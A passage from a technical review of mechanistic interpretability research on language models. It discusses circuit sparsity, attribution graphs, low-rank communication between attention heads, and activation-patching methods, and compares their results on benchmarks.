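Each column of A and the matching row of B define a new unit, which reads from a few of the original inputs and writes to a few of the original outputs. Yan and colleagues set a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries in A and B, and chose the entries so that the product gives nearly the same outputs as W on a sample of text. They then ranked the new units by their estimated effect on a task, kept the highest-ranked units, and held the others at their average values.

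Yan and colleagues compared their method with other ways of finding units, including transcoders (replacement networks that imitate a block of neurons with units that are rarely active). When the methods were equally accurate before pruning, their circuits generally needed fewer edges to reach the same performance on a task. This held for GPT-2 and for Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also tested exact factorisations without sparse connections as a control, and concluded that factorising the matrix doesn't explain the advantage by itself.

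This is better evidence about ordinary models than sparse training is, because the original weights determine the new units. In most of the experiments, however, the researchers replaced only one matrix and left the rest of the model dense. When they replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in the smallest GPT-2, they retrained the nonzero entries to stop the errors from building up.

The method also changes the wiring graph. If 100 inputs feed 100 outputs with equal weights, the original matrix has 10,000 connections, and each input reaches each output in one hop. Routing the inputs through one extra unit can produce the same outputs with 200 connections, but each path then takes two hops.

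### How much of a model one prediction needs

Two papers by the same group estimated how much of an ordinary model takes part in predicting a word, and reached opposite conclusions. Both treat the model as a graph with a node for the state of each word position at each stage. An edge is a contribution to one of those states, such as what one head moves from one position to another, the output of a block of neurons, or the residual stream's previous value. For a text of 100 words or word pieces, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has a graph of about 5 million edges.

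Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse or Dense?*, worked backwards from the final prediction. They kept every connected edge whose contribution was larger than some threshold and set the rest to zero. They measured the error by the total variation distance,

½ Σ |P(v) − P′(v)|, summed over all possible next words v

where P is the full model's prediction and P′ is the reduced model's. If the full model gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the reduced model gives each 0.5, the distance is 0.1.

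Across 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, the error fell roughly linearly as researchers restored edges. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the largest 30 per cent of the graph was enough to recover the most likely next word but little more of the prediction. The researchers concluded that language models generally compute densely and that circuit researchers' assumption of sparsity is doubtful.

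*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) reports "pervasive sparsity". In ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, about 0.1 per cent of the edges was enough to recover the most likely next word. About 1 per cent recovered 40 to 60 per cent of the total probability. Beyond that point, the prediction improved slowly, and a more faithful copy required about ten times as many edges.

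The main change was how they selected edges. The earlier method compared every contribution with one threshold for the whole model, which favours places where all contributions are large. The later method divides each contribution by the total entering the same node, then repeatedly adds the most important edge connected to those already chosen. The later texts were also about twice as long. Since the number of attention edges grows with the square of the length, this would reduce a fixed-size subgraph's share of the edges to about a quarter of what it was, which is far too small an effect to account for the difference.

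The later result is better evidence about the smallest subgraph that works, because a search that finds only a large subgraph may have missed a smaller one. The later search may have missed smaller subgraphs too, so the rest of the prediction might need fewer edges than that search found.

Even 0.1 per cent of the edges is a lot for someone who wants to read the circuit. In a graph of 5 million edges, that is about 5,000, and 1 per cent is 50,000. Each edge can also stand for many millions of weights, since a whole block of neurons counts as one edge. By comparison, the string-closing circuit has 9 edges, each a single weight.

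The smallest useful subgraphs also overlap heavily between texts. At 0.1 per cent of the graph, the subgraphs for two random texts typically shared about half of all the heads and blocks that either one used. Some of each subgraph is therefore general-purpose and explains little about how the model performs any one behaviour.

Both papers found that some predictions need more of the graph than others:

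- Predictions need more edges when the model is uncertain. The correlation is weak, averaging 0.22 across models in the later paper.
- Rare words need more edges than common ones, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.22 for word frequency in the later paper.
- In three of the five models tested for this in the earlier paper, predictions needed fewer edges as the preceding text grew longer.

Different models tend to need more edges on the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.48 in the earlier paper and 0.52 in the later one. The number of edges needed therefore depends partly on the text itself, and a circuit for an easy, predictable completion may be a poor guide to harder cases. Most tasks in circuit research have one clear answer, as the 20 Python tasks did, and causal sparsity is most likely to hold for such tasks.

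### Small weights as interference

A dense model has a huge number of small weights, and it isn't clear how many are useful. Many may be interference, a side effect of storing more features than the residual stream has channels. With 4,096 channels, at most 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular, so a model with a million features must use overlapping directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by 1/√4,096, or 1/64. A unit that reads one feature therefore also picks up about 1/64 of an unrelated one, even though that connection isn't useful.

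The amount of interference depends on how many features are active at once. If 100 are active and their overlaps have random signs, the interference adds up to about √100/64, or 16 per cent of the strength of one feature. With 10,000 active features it would be about 156 per cent, more than the strength of the feature itself, so overlaps that are harmless individually can matter together, as in the sum over paths.

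Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found interference in the connections between features in an 18-layer language model. Their cross-layer transcoder imitates the model's blocks of neurons using features that each read from one layer and can write to all later ones. Because these features communicate through the residual stream, nearly all of them have some weight connecting them to later features. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest weights led to or from features with no apparent relation to games.

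They then adjusted each weight V_ij, from feature i to feature j, by how often the two features are active together:

adjusted V_ij = V_ij × E[a_i a_j]/E[a_j]

Here a_i and a_j are the strengths of the features, and E is the average over a large body of text. Suppose each feature is active on 1 per cent of words, always with strength 1. The weight then stays the same if the two are always active together, shrinks to a hundredth of its original value if they are independent, and falls to zero if they are never active together. After the adjustment, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense.

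A large part of the wiring graph between features may consist of connections that never affect the model's behaviour, which would support the reply that most short paths are harmless. But the adjustment can also hide connections that matter. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two never occur together, so the adjustment removes the weight that suppresses the second feature. Ameisen and colleagues also found that some extremely small weights became important only because their features were often active together.

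The other possibility is that small weights are useful in combination. The single-weight experiments fit this, since hardly any weight in the dense models has a large effect by itself. So does the slow improvement beyond 1 per cent of the graph in the later density estimates, where many minor contributions each add a little to the prediction. Neither result rules out interference, because a model may have learned to compensate for interference it can't avoid, and removing that interference would then change the output.

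Researchers could separate the two explanations by removing all the suspected interference weights at once. If the network still performed well on varied text, it would not need those weights. A drop in performance would show that the weights matter together, even if removing any one of them had a negligible effect. Kalra and colleagues' results suggest that recurrent networks contain both kinds of weight, since accuracy stayed high as they pruned the smallest weights and then dropped sharply as they pruned more.

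### Attribution graphs and their path lengths

The same transcoders let researchers draw a graph of how a model produced a particular word. In the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, the nodes are the words of the prompt, the features active on it, the possible outputs, and error nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. The researchers hold fixed which positions the heads read from, so the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by the weight between them.

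Only about a hundred features are active at each word position, but even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on each other node along all paths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^(−1) − I

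where I is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct edges, the second covers paths of two edges, and so on. They keep the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

The table shows how the size of the graph depends on the share of influence retained, for a prompt where the model has to complete an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features or words rather than from errors or removed nodes.

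| Share of influence retained when choosing nodes | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

There is no obvious size at which the circuit is complete. Expanding it from 55 nodes to 236 raises the score by 0.17, so the many minor nodes still matter somewhat. For many prompts, the pruned graph has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which the researchers group by hand before interpreting them.

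Taking absolute values also prevents influences in these graphs from cancelling. If the six-unit network has only the two cancelling paths from A to E, each path gets half of the influence on E, so A gets a score of 1 even though raising A leaves E unchanged. Pruning by this score may therefore keep paths with no net effect.

The same formula gives the average path length from the words of the prompt to the output, weighting each path by its influence. Ameisen and colleagues compared two transcoders with 10 million features each. The average path length was 3.7 hops when each feature could write only to its own layer's output, and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder. The language model was the same, so the difference came entirely from the choice of units.

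In one example, the model has to complete an analogy in which Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to something else. With single-layer transcoders, the path includes seven features that all represent Copenhagen, each strengthening the next. With cross-layer transcoders, features in the first layer replace the whole chain because they can write directly to all later layers.

The shorter, cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it isn't necessarily a better description of the model. In the longer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of features then reinforced each other in a chain. The cross-layer graph omits these interactions, and the researchers say that it is unfaithful to the extent that the interactions occur in the underlying model.

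Neither 3.7 nor 2.3 is therefore the distance between input and output in the model itself. A critic who cited 2.3 to show that everything is close together would be relying partly on a decision to merge similar features, while a defender who cited 3.7 would be counting repeated copies of the same feature as separate steps. Both numbers also omit any path that works by changing where attention heads read, since the method holds attention patterns fixed.

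## Low-rank communication between distant parts

Even if short paths give every unit an appreciable influence on every other, defenders of circuit research can argue that what passes between two groups of units may fit into a few numbers, such as a total or a difference. An analyst studying one group would then need only those numbers from the other, however short the paths between them. The evidence that communication is this limited is fairly good for pairs of attention heads on particular tasks, but thin for larger groups.

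### Effective rank

Let J be a table of influences with a column for each unit in a sending group and a row for each unit in a receiving group. Any such table is a sum of simple patterns, which researchers find by singular value decomposition:

J = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + σ_2 u_2 v_2^T + …

Each term takes one weighted sum of the senders (with weights v_k), multiplies it by a singular value σ_k, and distributes the result over the receivers in the proportions u_k. The singular values are in decreasing order, and the rank is the number of them that aren't zero. The effective rank is the number of terms that carry nearly all of the signal, for example the fewest that account for 99 per cent of the sum of the squared singular values.

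Here is an example with four senders and four receivers.

| Influence on | Sender 1 | Sender 2 | Sender 3 | Sender 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver 1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Receiver 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Receiver 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Receiver 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Every sender influences every receiver, and the rank is 4. But the singular values are 4, 2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the first two account for 99.6 per cent of the sum of squares, so the effective rank is 2. The receivers depend almost entirely on two numbers, the total of senders 1 and 2 and the total of senders 3 and 4. Predicting each receiver from these totals alone gives an error of a tenth of the difference between two senders.

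The same method works on a table of covariances, which measure how strongly each unit in one group varies with each unit in the other. If all the variables are jointly Gaussian, the rank of this table is the smallest number of values one must compute from the first group to capture all its information about the second.

The 99 per cent rule depends on the scale of the signals. Suppose one group passes two independent signals to another without error, one with a standard deviation of 100 and the other with a standard deviation of 1. The singular values of the covariance table are 10,000 and 1, so the rule counts one signal, although the receivers get both. For Gaussian variables, an analyst can avoid this by first rescaling each group so that every direction has a variance of 1. The singular values are then correlations ρ_k, and the two groups share

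−½ Σ log₂(1 − ρ_k²) bits

of information. A correlation of 0.9 contributes 1.2 bits and a correlation of 0.1 contributes 0.007.

### Wentworth's simulation

In 2021, Wentworth tested whether distant parts of a large network share only a few numbers. Computing which details of one part matter to another is extremely hard for networks in general, so he used a linear Gaussian network, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus independent noise. He placed 50,000 variables on a plane, joined neighbouring ones into triangles, and drew the weights from a normal distribution with variance 2/3.

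Wentworth then picked two neighbourhoods of 109 and 129 variables, far apart on the plane, and computed the covariances between them. The covariance matrix could have had 109 nonzero singular values, but it had at most 7, and he thought only about 3 were real and the rest were rounding errors. A third neighbourhood gave a similar result, with at most 8 nonzero values and probably 3. In other runs, the summary sometimes had 2, 4 or 5 variables.

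The two most important summary variables of the first neighbourhood were almost the same whether Wentworth compared it with the second neighbourhood or the third, with correlations of about 0.996. An analyst could therefore compute one short summary and use it for several distant regions. As he enlarged a neighbourhood, the number of variables on its boundary grew but the summary did not, so the summary is much smaller than the Markov blanket that the boundary forms.

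The result depends on the weights. If they are low enough, noise removes all information over a distance. If they are high enough, one giant component dominates the whole system. Communication is low-rank in both cases, but for uninteresting reasons. Wentworth chose weights at the threshold between the two and argued that a system with short summaries at that threshold should have them everywhere.

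The singular values printed in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* begin 598,000, 121, 0.19, 0.001 and 0.0002, and their effective rank depends on the cutoff used. The 99 per cent rule gives a rank of 1, because the first value is almost 5,000 times the second. But the second could still carry a nearly perfect signal on a smaller scale. Wentworth's count of about 3 includes such signals, because he discarded only values small enough to be rounding errors.

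He also tried random graphs, which he had expected to abstract badly. The summaries grew to 10 or 12 variables, and their agreement across vantage points was "hit-and-miss".

This weakens half of his worry. If the neighbourhoods were about as large as those on the plane, a dozen numbers were enough to replace about a hundred variables only a few hops away, so short paths don't force two regions to exchange much detail. The poor agreement is a more serious problem for an analyst, who wants one summary of a region that works for the rest of the network. If fifty other regions each depended on a different dozen numbers, the analyst would need 600 numbers to summarise about a hundred variables.

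The experiment was also informal. Wentworth described typical runs but did not give the degree or weights of the random graphs. The threshold depends on how many parents each variable has, so weights that are critical on the plane may not be critical on a random graph. His result gives reason to doubt that communication in random graphs is always high-rank, but it doesn't establish how often it is low-rank.

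### What mixing does in an expander

A calculation answers the question for one kind of expander, a layered network with n units per layer in which each unit has D inputs and D outputs and every weight is 1/D. Each unit therefore averages its inputs.

1. Split the values in a layer into their overall average and the deviations from it. The deviations add up to zero.
2. The next layer has the same overall average, because every unit feeds the same number of others. The new deviations also add up to zero.
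3. Measure the size of the deviations by the square root of their sum of squares. The expander's second eigenvalue limits how much can survive a layer. In a random graph it is about 2√(D − 1), so at most 2√(D − 1)/D of the deviations' size remains.
4. After t layers, at most [2√(D − 1)/D]^t remains. For D = 8 the factor is 0.66 per layer, which leaves 1.6 per cent after ten layers.

That is the worst case, since it applies even to a pattern that someone has matched to the wiring. If the inputs vary independently by equal amounts and each layer has new random connections, the average takes over sooner. Its share of an output's variance is about

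1/(1 + (n − 1)/D^t)

The table gives both quantities for 4,096 units per layer and D = 8.

| Layers | Most that can remain of any deviation | Share of output variance due to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 19% | 50% |
| 6 | 8% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 4% | 99.98% |
| 10 | 1.6% | more than 99.99% |

At about six layers, short paths also join nearly every input to every output. The mixing that makes hop distance useless therefore produces a rank-one interface, so an analyst could replace 4,096 distant units with their average. Changing the size of the equal weights scales the average and the deviations by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

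A network like this could only report the average of its input, however, and training produces weights of both signs. Random signs remove the advantage of the average. To compare the two cases, it helps to have a smoother version of effective rank called the participation ratio:

(Σσ_k²)² / Σσ_k⁴

It equals r if there are r equal singular values and the rest are zero, and it is lower if a few values dominate. In the example with four senders it is about 1.5. For t layers of random signs, whatever the size of the weights, it is about

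n/(1 + t(1 − 1/D))

With 4,096 units, D = 8 and ten layers, this is about 420 for random signs and 1 for equal positive weights, even though the two networks can have the same wiring graph. Random signs still compress the signal, but 420 numbers are too many to be a short summary.

Learned weights can behave in either way, or in neither. A unit that subtracts one input from another passes on their difference, which equal positive weights would suppress. The two-lane network carries two separate signals to its last layer. In a transformer, the residual stream carries every pattern forward unchanged unless a later component writes something that cancels it. An expander's mixing therefore doesn't imply that a trained network communicates at low rank.

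### Limits built into attention heads

Transformers do have one limit on rank in their architecture. An attention head decides how strongly word position i should read from position j by computing a score from their residual streams x_i and x_j:

score = x_i^T Ω x_j, where Ω = W_Q W_K^T

W_Q and W_K each reduce the stream to a much shorter vector, and the head compares the two vectors. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 channels and the short vectors have 64 entries. Ω therefore has 589,824 entries but rank at most 64. A second pair of matrices determines what the head copies from position j and how it writes the result into the stream at position i. The product of that pair also has rank at most 64.

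This limit applies to each head separately. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, each limited to 64 dimensions, so together the heads of one layer could read from or write to all 768 dimensions of the stream. The blocks of neurons have no such limit, since each has more neurons than the stream has dimensions. For the low-rank reply to hold, heads would have to use far fewer directions than the architecture allows.

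### Channels between heads in GPT-2

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) studies the heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to". The right continuation is Anna, the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found a duplicate-token head in layer 3 that detects the repeated name. Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 use its output to reduce the attention of a name-mover head in layer 9 to that name. The name-mover head then copies the other name to the output.

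Merullo and colleagues began with a score that Elhage and colleagues had proposed for how well one head's output matches another's input:

‖W_1 W_2‖ / (‖W_1‖ ‖W_2‖)

Here W_1 is the earlier head's write matrix, W_2 is the later head's read matrix, and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For whole heads, the score did not reliably identify the pairs already known to interact. It worked much better after the researchers split a head's matrix into its 64 singular directions. In one inhibition head, a single direction scored five standard deviations above the average for its match with the name-mover head.

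The channel from each inhibition head to the name-mover head had one dimension, and the channel from the duplicate-token head to the inhibition heads, which crosses several layers, had two. Removing an inhibition head's best direction reduced the name-mover head's preference for the right name by 7 to 14 per cent in most cases. Merullo and colleagues also confirmed the channels by patching, which replaces internal values with values from another run. But even in this heavily studied circuit, they found no similar channel for a third kind of interaction, in which an earlier head affects the keys, the vectors that determine whether later heads read from a position.

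A narrow channel can also limit what a model can do. In another task, GPT-2 read a list of objects, then a shuffled copy with one left out, and had to name the missing object. The researchers varied three coordinates, one for each of three directions from the inhibition heads, and recorded which object the name-mover head attended to. Each position in the list had its own region of this three-dimensional space. With around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up.

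Setting the three coordinates by hand to suit the right answer raised accuracy from 64 to 86 per cent with three objects. With eight objects, it raised accuracy to about 51 per cent, roughly what the unaltered model achieved with four. The channel therefore had capacity that the model did not use well. These gains are good evidence that the three coordinates strongly affect which object the model chooses, but they don't rule out other influences.

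### Which directions a head uses

The weights determine which channels are possible, and the input determines which ones carry a signal. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split the score of a head in GPT-2 small into 64 contributions, one for each singular direction:

score = Σ (x_i^T u_k) σ_k (v_k^T x_j)

They treated the largest set of contributions whose sum is zero or less as noise, and the rest as signal. For contributions of 5, 3, 1, 0.8, −0.3, −0.5 and −1.1, the last five add up to −0.1, so they are noise and the first two are the signal. The signal adds up to 8, close to the full score of 7.9.

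On 256 prompts like those Merullo and colleagues used, the signal typically had 20 or fewer directions, and often only two or three. It also had few directions on ordinary text. A head that attends to the previous word mainly used one direction, and one of the inhibition heads used about six. The duplicate-token head used a broad set, which makes sense because it has to compare whole words. So the signal is low-rank for some tasks, but not for attention in general.

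In the same experiments, most earlier heads wrote at least something into the directions that a given later head could read, so a graph of all these contributions was dense and hard to interpret. When Franco and Crovella kept only the signal directions, most contributions became small and a few heads known to matter in the circuit stood out. In this case the low-rank reply also supports the first reply, that most paths carry little influence, because keeping only the signal directions shows which paths are strong.

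The definition of noise can include large contributions that happen to cancel on one input but may not on another. The method therefore describes how one score arises but doesn't establish that the head can never use the other directions.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) found that the sparse signals don't come merely from a few large singular values in the weights. In Pythia-160M, one to four directions were typically enough to reproduce how much more a head favoured one position than it favoured the others on average. Training reduced this number. Randomly rotating the singular directions while keeping the singular values removed the sparsity, and some of the largest contributions came from directions with the smallest singular values.

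They explain this with a small model whose features are known. If a head has to attend whenever one feature is present at the reading position and another is present at the position it reads from, training tends to align a pair of singular directions with those two features. The head then needs only that pair when no other features matter. They proved that the alignment is exact for one pair of features under idealised conditions, and found it in simulations with several pairs.

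Choosing channels by the large singular values of a weight matrix can therefore select the wrong ones. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) gives a related example, in which signals along the directions with the smallest singular values cause attention sinks, positions that draw attention from many others. Suppressing large parts of the spectrum did little damage to predictions as long as the sinks were preserved.

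In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) made the search more precise by treating each combination of an earlier component and a singular direction as a separate candidate. For each position that a head attended to, they removed the most important candidates one at a time until the head's attention to that position fell below a threshold. Across three tasks in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, most of the resulting signals used a single direction.

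The circuits also became smaller. For the task with two names, the average circuit in Gemma-2 2B had 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 nodes and 7,086 edges under an earlier version of the method. A one-dimensional signal can still be hard to understand. A language model could describe 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small well enough to pass a statistical test, but only 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B.

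These results are more about where a head attends than about what it copies from there. The name-mover head may need only a few directions to find the right name, but it must be able to copy any of a large number of names, so the channel that carries the names has to use more directions.

### Low rank without locality

A low rank doesn't make a signal local. In the six-unit network with every weight at 0.25, A and B each influence both E and F by 0.125. This network has no boundary, but its table of influences has rank one because only the sum A + B reaches E and F. The two-lane network has a higher effective rank, although its lanes are nearly separate. Its table has 9 for the influence within each lane and 0.06 for each influence between lanes, which gives singular values of 9.06 and 8.94 and an effective rank of 2.

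Trained transformers contain signals that are simple and widespread. According to *Attention Sinks* (2025), heads that attend to a sink can add the same vector to many word positions, making their representations cluster in later layers. The vector defines a single direction, but much of the later computation can use it. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, also report a surprising degree of global coordination across attention heads. Their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, attributes attention sinks to low-dimensional control signals. An analyst can describe such a signal with one number but can't treat the units that receive it as independent.

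Low-rank parts can also combine into high-rank communication. Suppose each of 20 word positions reads equally from all 20. The table of how much each position reads from each position has rank one. Language models don't let a position read from later ones, so they set those entries to zero. The resulting triangular table, whose remaining entries are all equal, has rank 20.

*Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) reports this effect in trained models with an unusual form of attention. The effective rank was 2.3 to 9.6 for the table of similarities between positions before masking, depending on the size of the vectors compared, and about 40 for the final attention tables. In a model with ordinary attention, cutting the attention tables to rank 33 gave a perplexity of 10.6, and cutting them to rank 3 gave 49.7. The pattern of which positions read from which across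 a text can therefore need many dimensions, even if the decision at each position needs few.

### When the channels add up

Even if each pair of attention heads communicates through only a few dimensions, larger groups of heads may communicate through many. The last six layers of GPT-2 small contain 72 heads. If each head computed its attention using three directions at the query position and three others at the key position, the heads could together depend on 432 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions on a single input. The total would be lower if heads shared directions, and could be higher if it included the directions they copy.

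The channels a model uses also depend on the input. In GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues found two distinct groups of circuits, depending on which of the two names came first. The name-mover head took part in both but received very different signals. When the correct name came second, the signal marked it as the second item in a pair, and when it came first, the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, the circuits varied more with the wording than with the order of the names.

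The multilingual model mGPT used many of the same components in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but part of the signal depended on the language. A graph of components alone would miss this difference. Similarly, *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) concludes that one attention head can carry out several independent computations along different singular directions. Each computation may be simple enough to study, but a summary of the head has to include all of them.

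*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) illustrates how quickly directions accumulate. A model had to recall codewords from earlier in a text, and some heads learned to attend to where the relevant codeword first appeared. In each example, a head writes a single vector at the position where the model answers. Across examples with 512 different codewords, the outputs had a participation ratio of about 22.

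An analyst can include this variation by computing a table of influences for each of many inputs and stacking the tables on top of one another. Suppose there are four senders, and each of four prompts lets a different one through. Each table has rank one, but the stack has rank four, so a summary of the senders that works for all four prompts needs at least four numbers. Averaging the tables could hide this, because the average might have rank one.

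The interface between two large parts of a transformer is narrow only if the stacked table, with all the units on each side included, has a low effective rank across varied text. The measurements on attention heads mostly cover one head or one pair at a time, on a few tasks. They support low-rank communication at that scale, but they don't show whether the combined channels are narrow enough for an analyst to study one part of a model without the rest.

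## Intervention tests in place of the wiring diagram

A third reply rejects step 2 of the argument, the claim that only distance can justify ignoring the rest of a network. Researchers can change the rest of the network and see whether the behaviour changes. If it doesn't, they can leave the rest out of the explanation, however close it is in the wiring graph. This reply works well when individual units account for a behaviour on their own. It is weaker when units act together or can replace one another, and short paths make some of those cases harder to detect.

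### Total, direct and indirect effects

Take three units, X, M and Y, where X feeds M and Y, and M feeds Y:

M = 2X

Y = X + 3M + XM

X and M could be attention heads in successive layers of a language model, and Y could be the model's preference for one name over another. Each unit is one hop from the other two. On the original input, X is 0, so M and Y are also 0. On a second, counterfactual input, X is 1, M is 2 and Y is 9.

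Let x and m be the original values of X and M, and x′ and m′ their counterfactual values. The total effect of X is the change in Y when X changes and M responds. The direct effect is the change in Y when X changes but M keeps its original value. The indirect effect through M is the change in Y when M takes its counterfactual value and X does not:

- total effect = Y(x′, m′) − Y(x, m) = 9
- direct effect = Y(x′, m) − Y(x, m) = 1
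- indirect effect = Y(x, m′) − Y(x, m) = 6

Activation patching measures such effects in a real network.

1. Run the network on the original input and record the output.
2. Run it on the counterfactual input and store the internal values.
3. Run it on the original input again, but replace one unit's value with the stored one and let all later units recompute.
4. Compare the outputs of the two runs on the original input.

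Patching X gives its total effect on Y, 9, because M recomputes. Patching M gives the indirect effect, 6. Path patching replaces the value on only one connection. If Y receives the counterfactual value of X while M still receives the original, Y rises by 1, which is the direct effect. If only M receives the counterfactual value, Y rises by 6. Most of X's effect on Y therefore takes the two-hop route through M, even though X also connects directly to Y.

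The direct and indirect effects add up to 7, not 9, because the term XM contributes only when both X and M change. The direction of the test matters for the same reason. If researchers start from the counterfactual run and restore the original value of M, Y falls from 9 to 1, so the measured importance of M is 8 instead of 6.

Tan and colleagues define the interaction between two connections as the effect of patching both minus the effects of patching each one alone:

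I(e_1, e_2) = δ_12 − δ_1 − δ_2

For the connections from X and M into Y, this is 9 − 1 − 6 = 2. They prove that if two signals enter the same component and the changes to them are small, the interaction is approximately

d_1^T Q d_2

where d_1 and d_2 are the changes and Q is the table of second derivatives of the output with respect to the component's input. If Q is zero, the effects simply add up. Otherwise, no single importance score per connection can predict what happens when researchers patch several at once.

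Results also depend on the counterfactual input. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a sentence that the model should complete with one of two names. If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the test measures how the model prefers the right name to a random one, which is a different task from producing the right name. Counterfactual patching has an advantage over setting units to zero because it gives each patched unit a value that the unit would really have on some input.

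### A gradient shortcut

Exact patching requires a separate run for every unit or connection. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 507,904 connections from one head to a later one, so testing each of them on one input takes 507,904 runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂Y/∂a

Here a is a signal's original value and a′ is its counterfactual value. Running the model once on each input gives the values, and one backward pass gives all the derivatives, so the number of runs doesn't grow with the number of connections.

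In the three-unit example, the derivative with respect to M on the original input is 3. M changes by 2, so the estimate is 6, which is exact. The estimate fails when the slope changes between the original and patched values of M. Suppose M had no effect on Y until M exceeded 1.2, after which Y rose by 1 for each further unit of M. Patching M from 0 to 2 would raise Y by 0.8, but the estimate would be zero because the slope at 0 is zero.

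Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between the two values. The slopes at 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Multiplying their average, 0.4, by the change of 2 gives the correct answer, 0.8. In a real network, researchers can move the input from the original to the counterfactual in five steps, which takes about five runs. If they instead move the internal values of one layer at a time, they need about five runs per layer, or 160 for a 32-layer model.

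### Which methods recover circuits

Mueller and colleagues compared these methods on completing sentences with one of two names, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. They scored a circuit by its faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the model's preference for one answer over another. N is the whole model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit patched, and ∅ is the model with everything patched. If the three preferences are 4 for N, 3 for C and 0 for ∅, the faithfulness is 0.75. They measured it for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them, and took the area between the resulting curve and 1 as the error.

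They also trained a transformer to contain a known circuit. For this model, a method's score is roughly the probability that it ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it. Guessing would score 0.5.

The table shows some of the results. Lower is better except in the last column.

| Method | Two names, GPT-2 small | Two names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit |
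|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | too slow | 0.28 |
| Gradient estimate | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients over internal values | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Gradient estimate for whole units | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
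| Information flow routes | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Integrated gradients over inputs performed best on average across the benchmark. The information flow routes method uses no interventions and keeps a connection if the sender's output closely resembles the receiver's input. It usually did better than random scores but worse than the gradient methods.

Some of this advantage comes from the scoring. As Mueller and colleagues acknowledge, methods that search with counterfactual patches benefit from a test that uses the same kind of patch. On the known circuit, which avoids this problem, information flow routes did as well as integrated gradients over inputs. The benchmark is good evidence that estimated interventions predict the results of real ones, but weaker evidence that they identify the right mechanism.

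Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples because exact patching is slow. It also tests one connection at a time, while the score depends on patching everything outside the circuit at once. Small effects can add up, as they did in the sum over paths, and interactions like the one between X and M can change the total further.

Circuits built by choosing whole units did badly partly because including a unit means including all its outgoing connections. In the model with 32 layers of 32 heads, a head in the first layer has 992 connections to later heads. The more connections each unit has, the more irrelevant ones a circuit of whole units contains.

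### What the search costs without hop locality

If hop locality were true and researchers knew that units more than five hops apart never interacted, they could skip testing those pairs. A network of 4,096 units has 8,386,560 pairs. On the wrapped grid, only 122,880 of these, or one in 68, are within five hops. In the random graph of degree 8, about 8.35 million pairs are within five hops, so the same rule would eliminate almost none. On a grid of about a million units, the rule would leave 31 million of 550 billion pairs to test.

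Researchers can measure the influence between all pairs of the 4,096 units in 4,096 runs, by patching each unit once and recording all the others. They need a separate run for each pair only to find out what happens when both units change together. Testing every group of three would take 11.4 billion runs.

Hop locality would also let researchers test several units in the same run. If no effect travelled more than five hops on the grid, they could patch 32 well-separated units at once and still tell which patch caused each change. Measuring all the influences would then take 128 runs instead of 4,096. In the random graph, the effects of any two patches could overlap almost anywhere.

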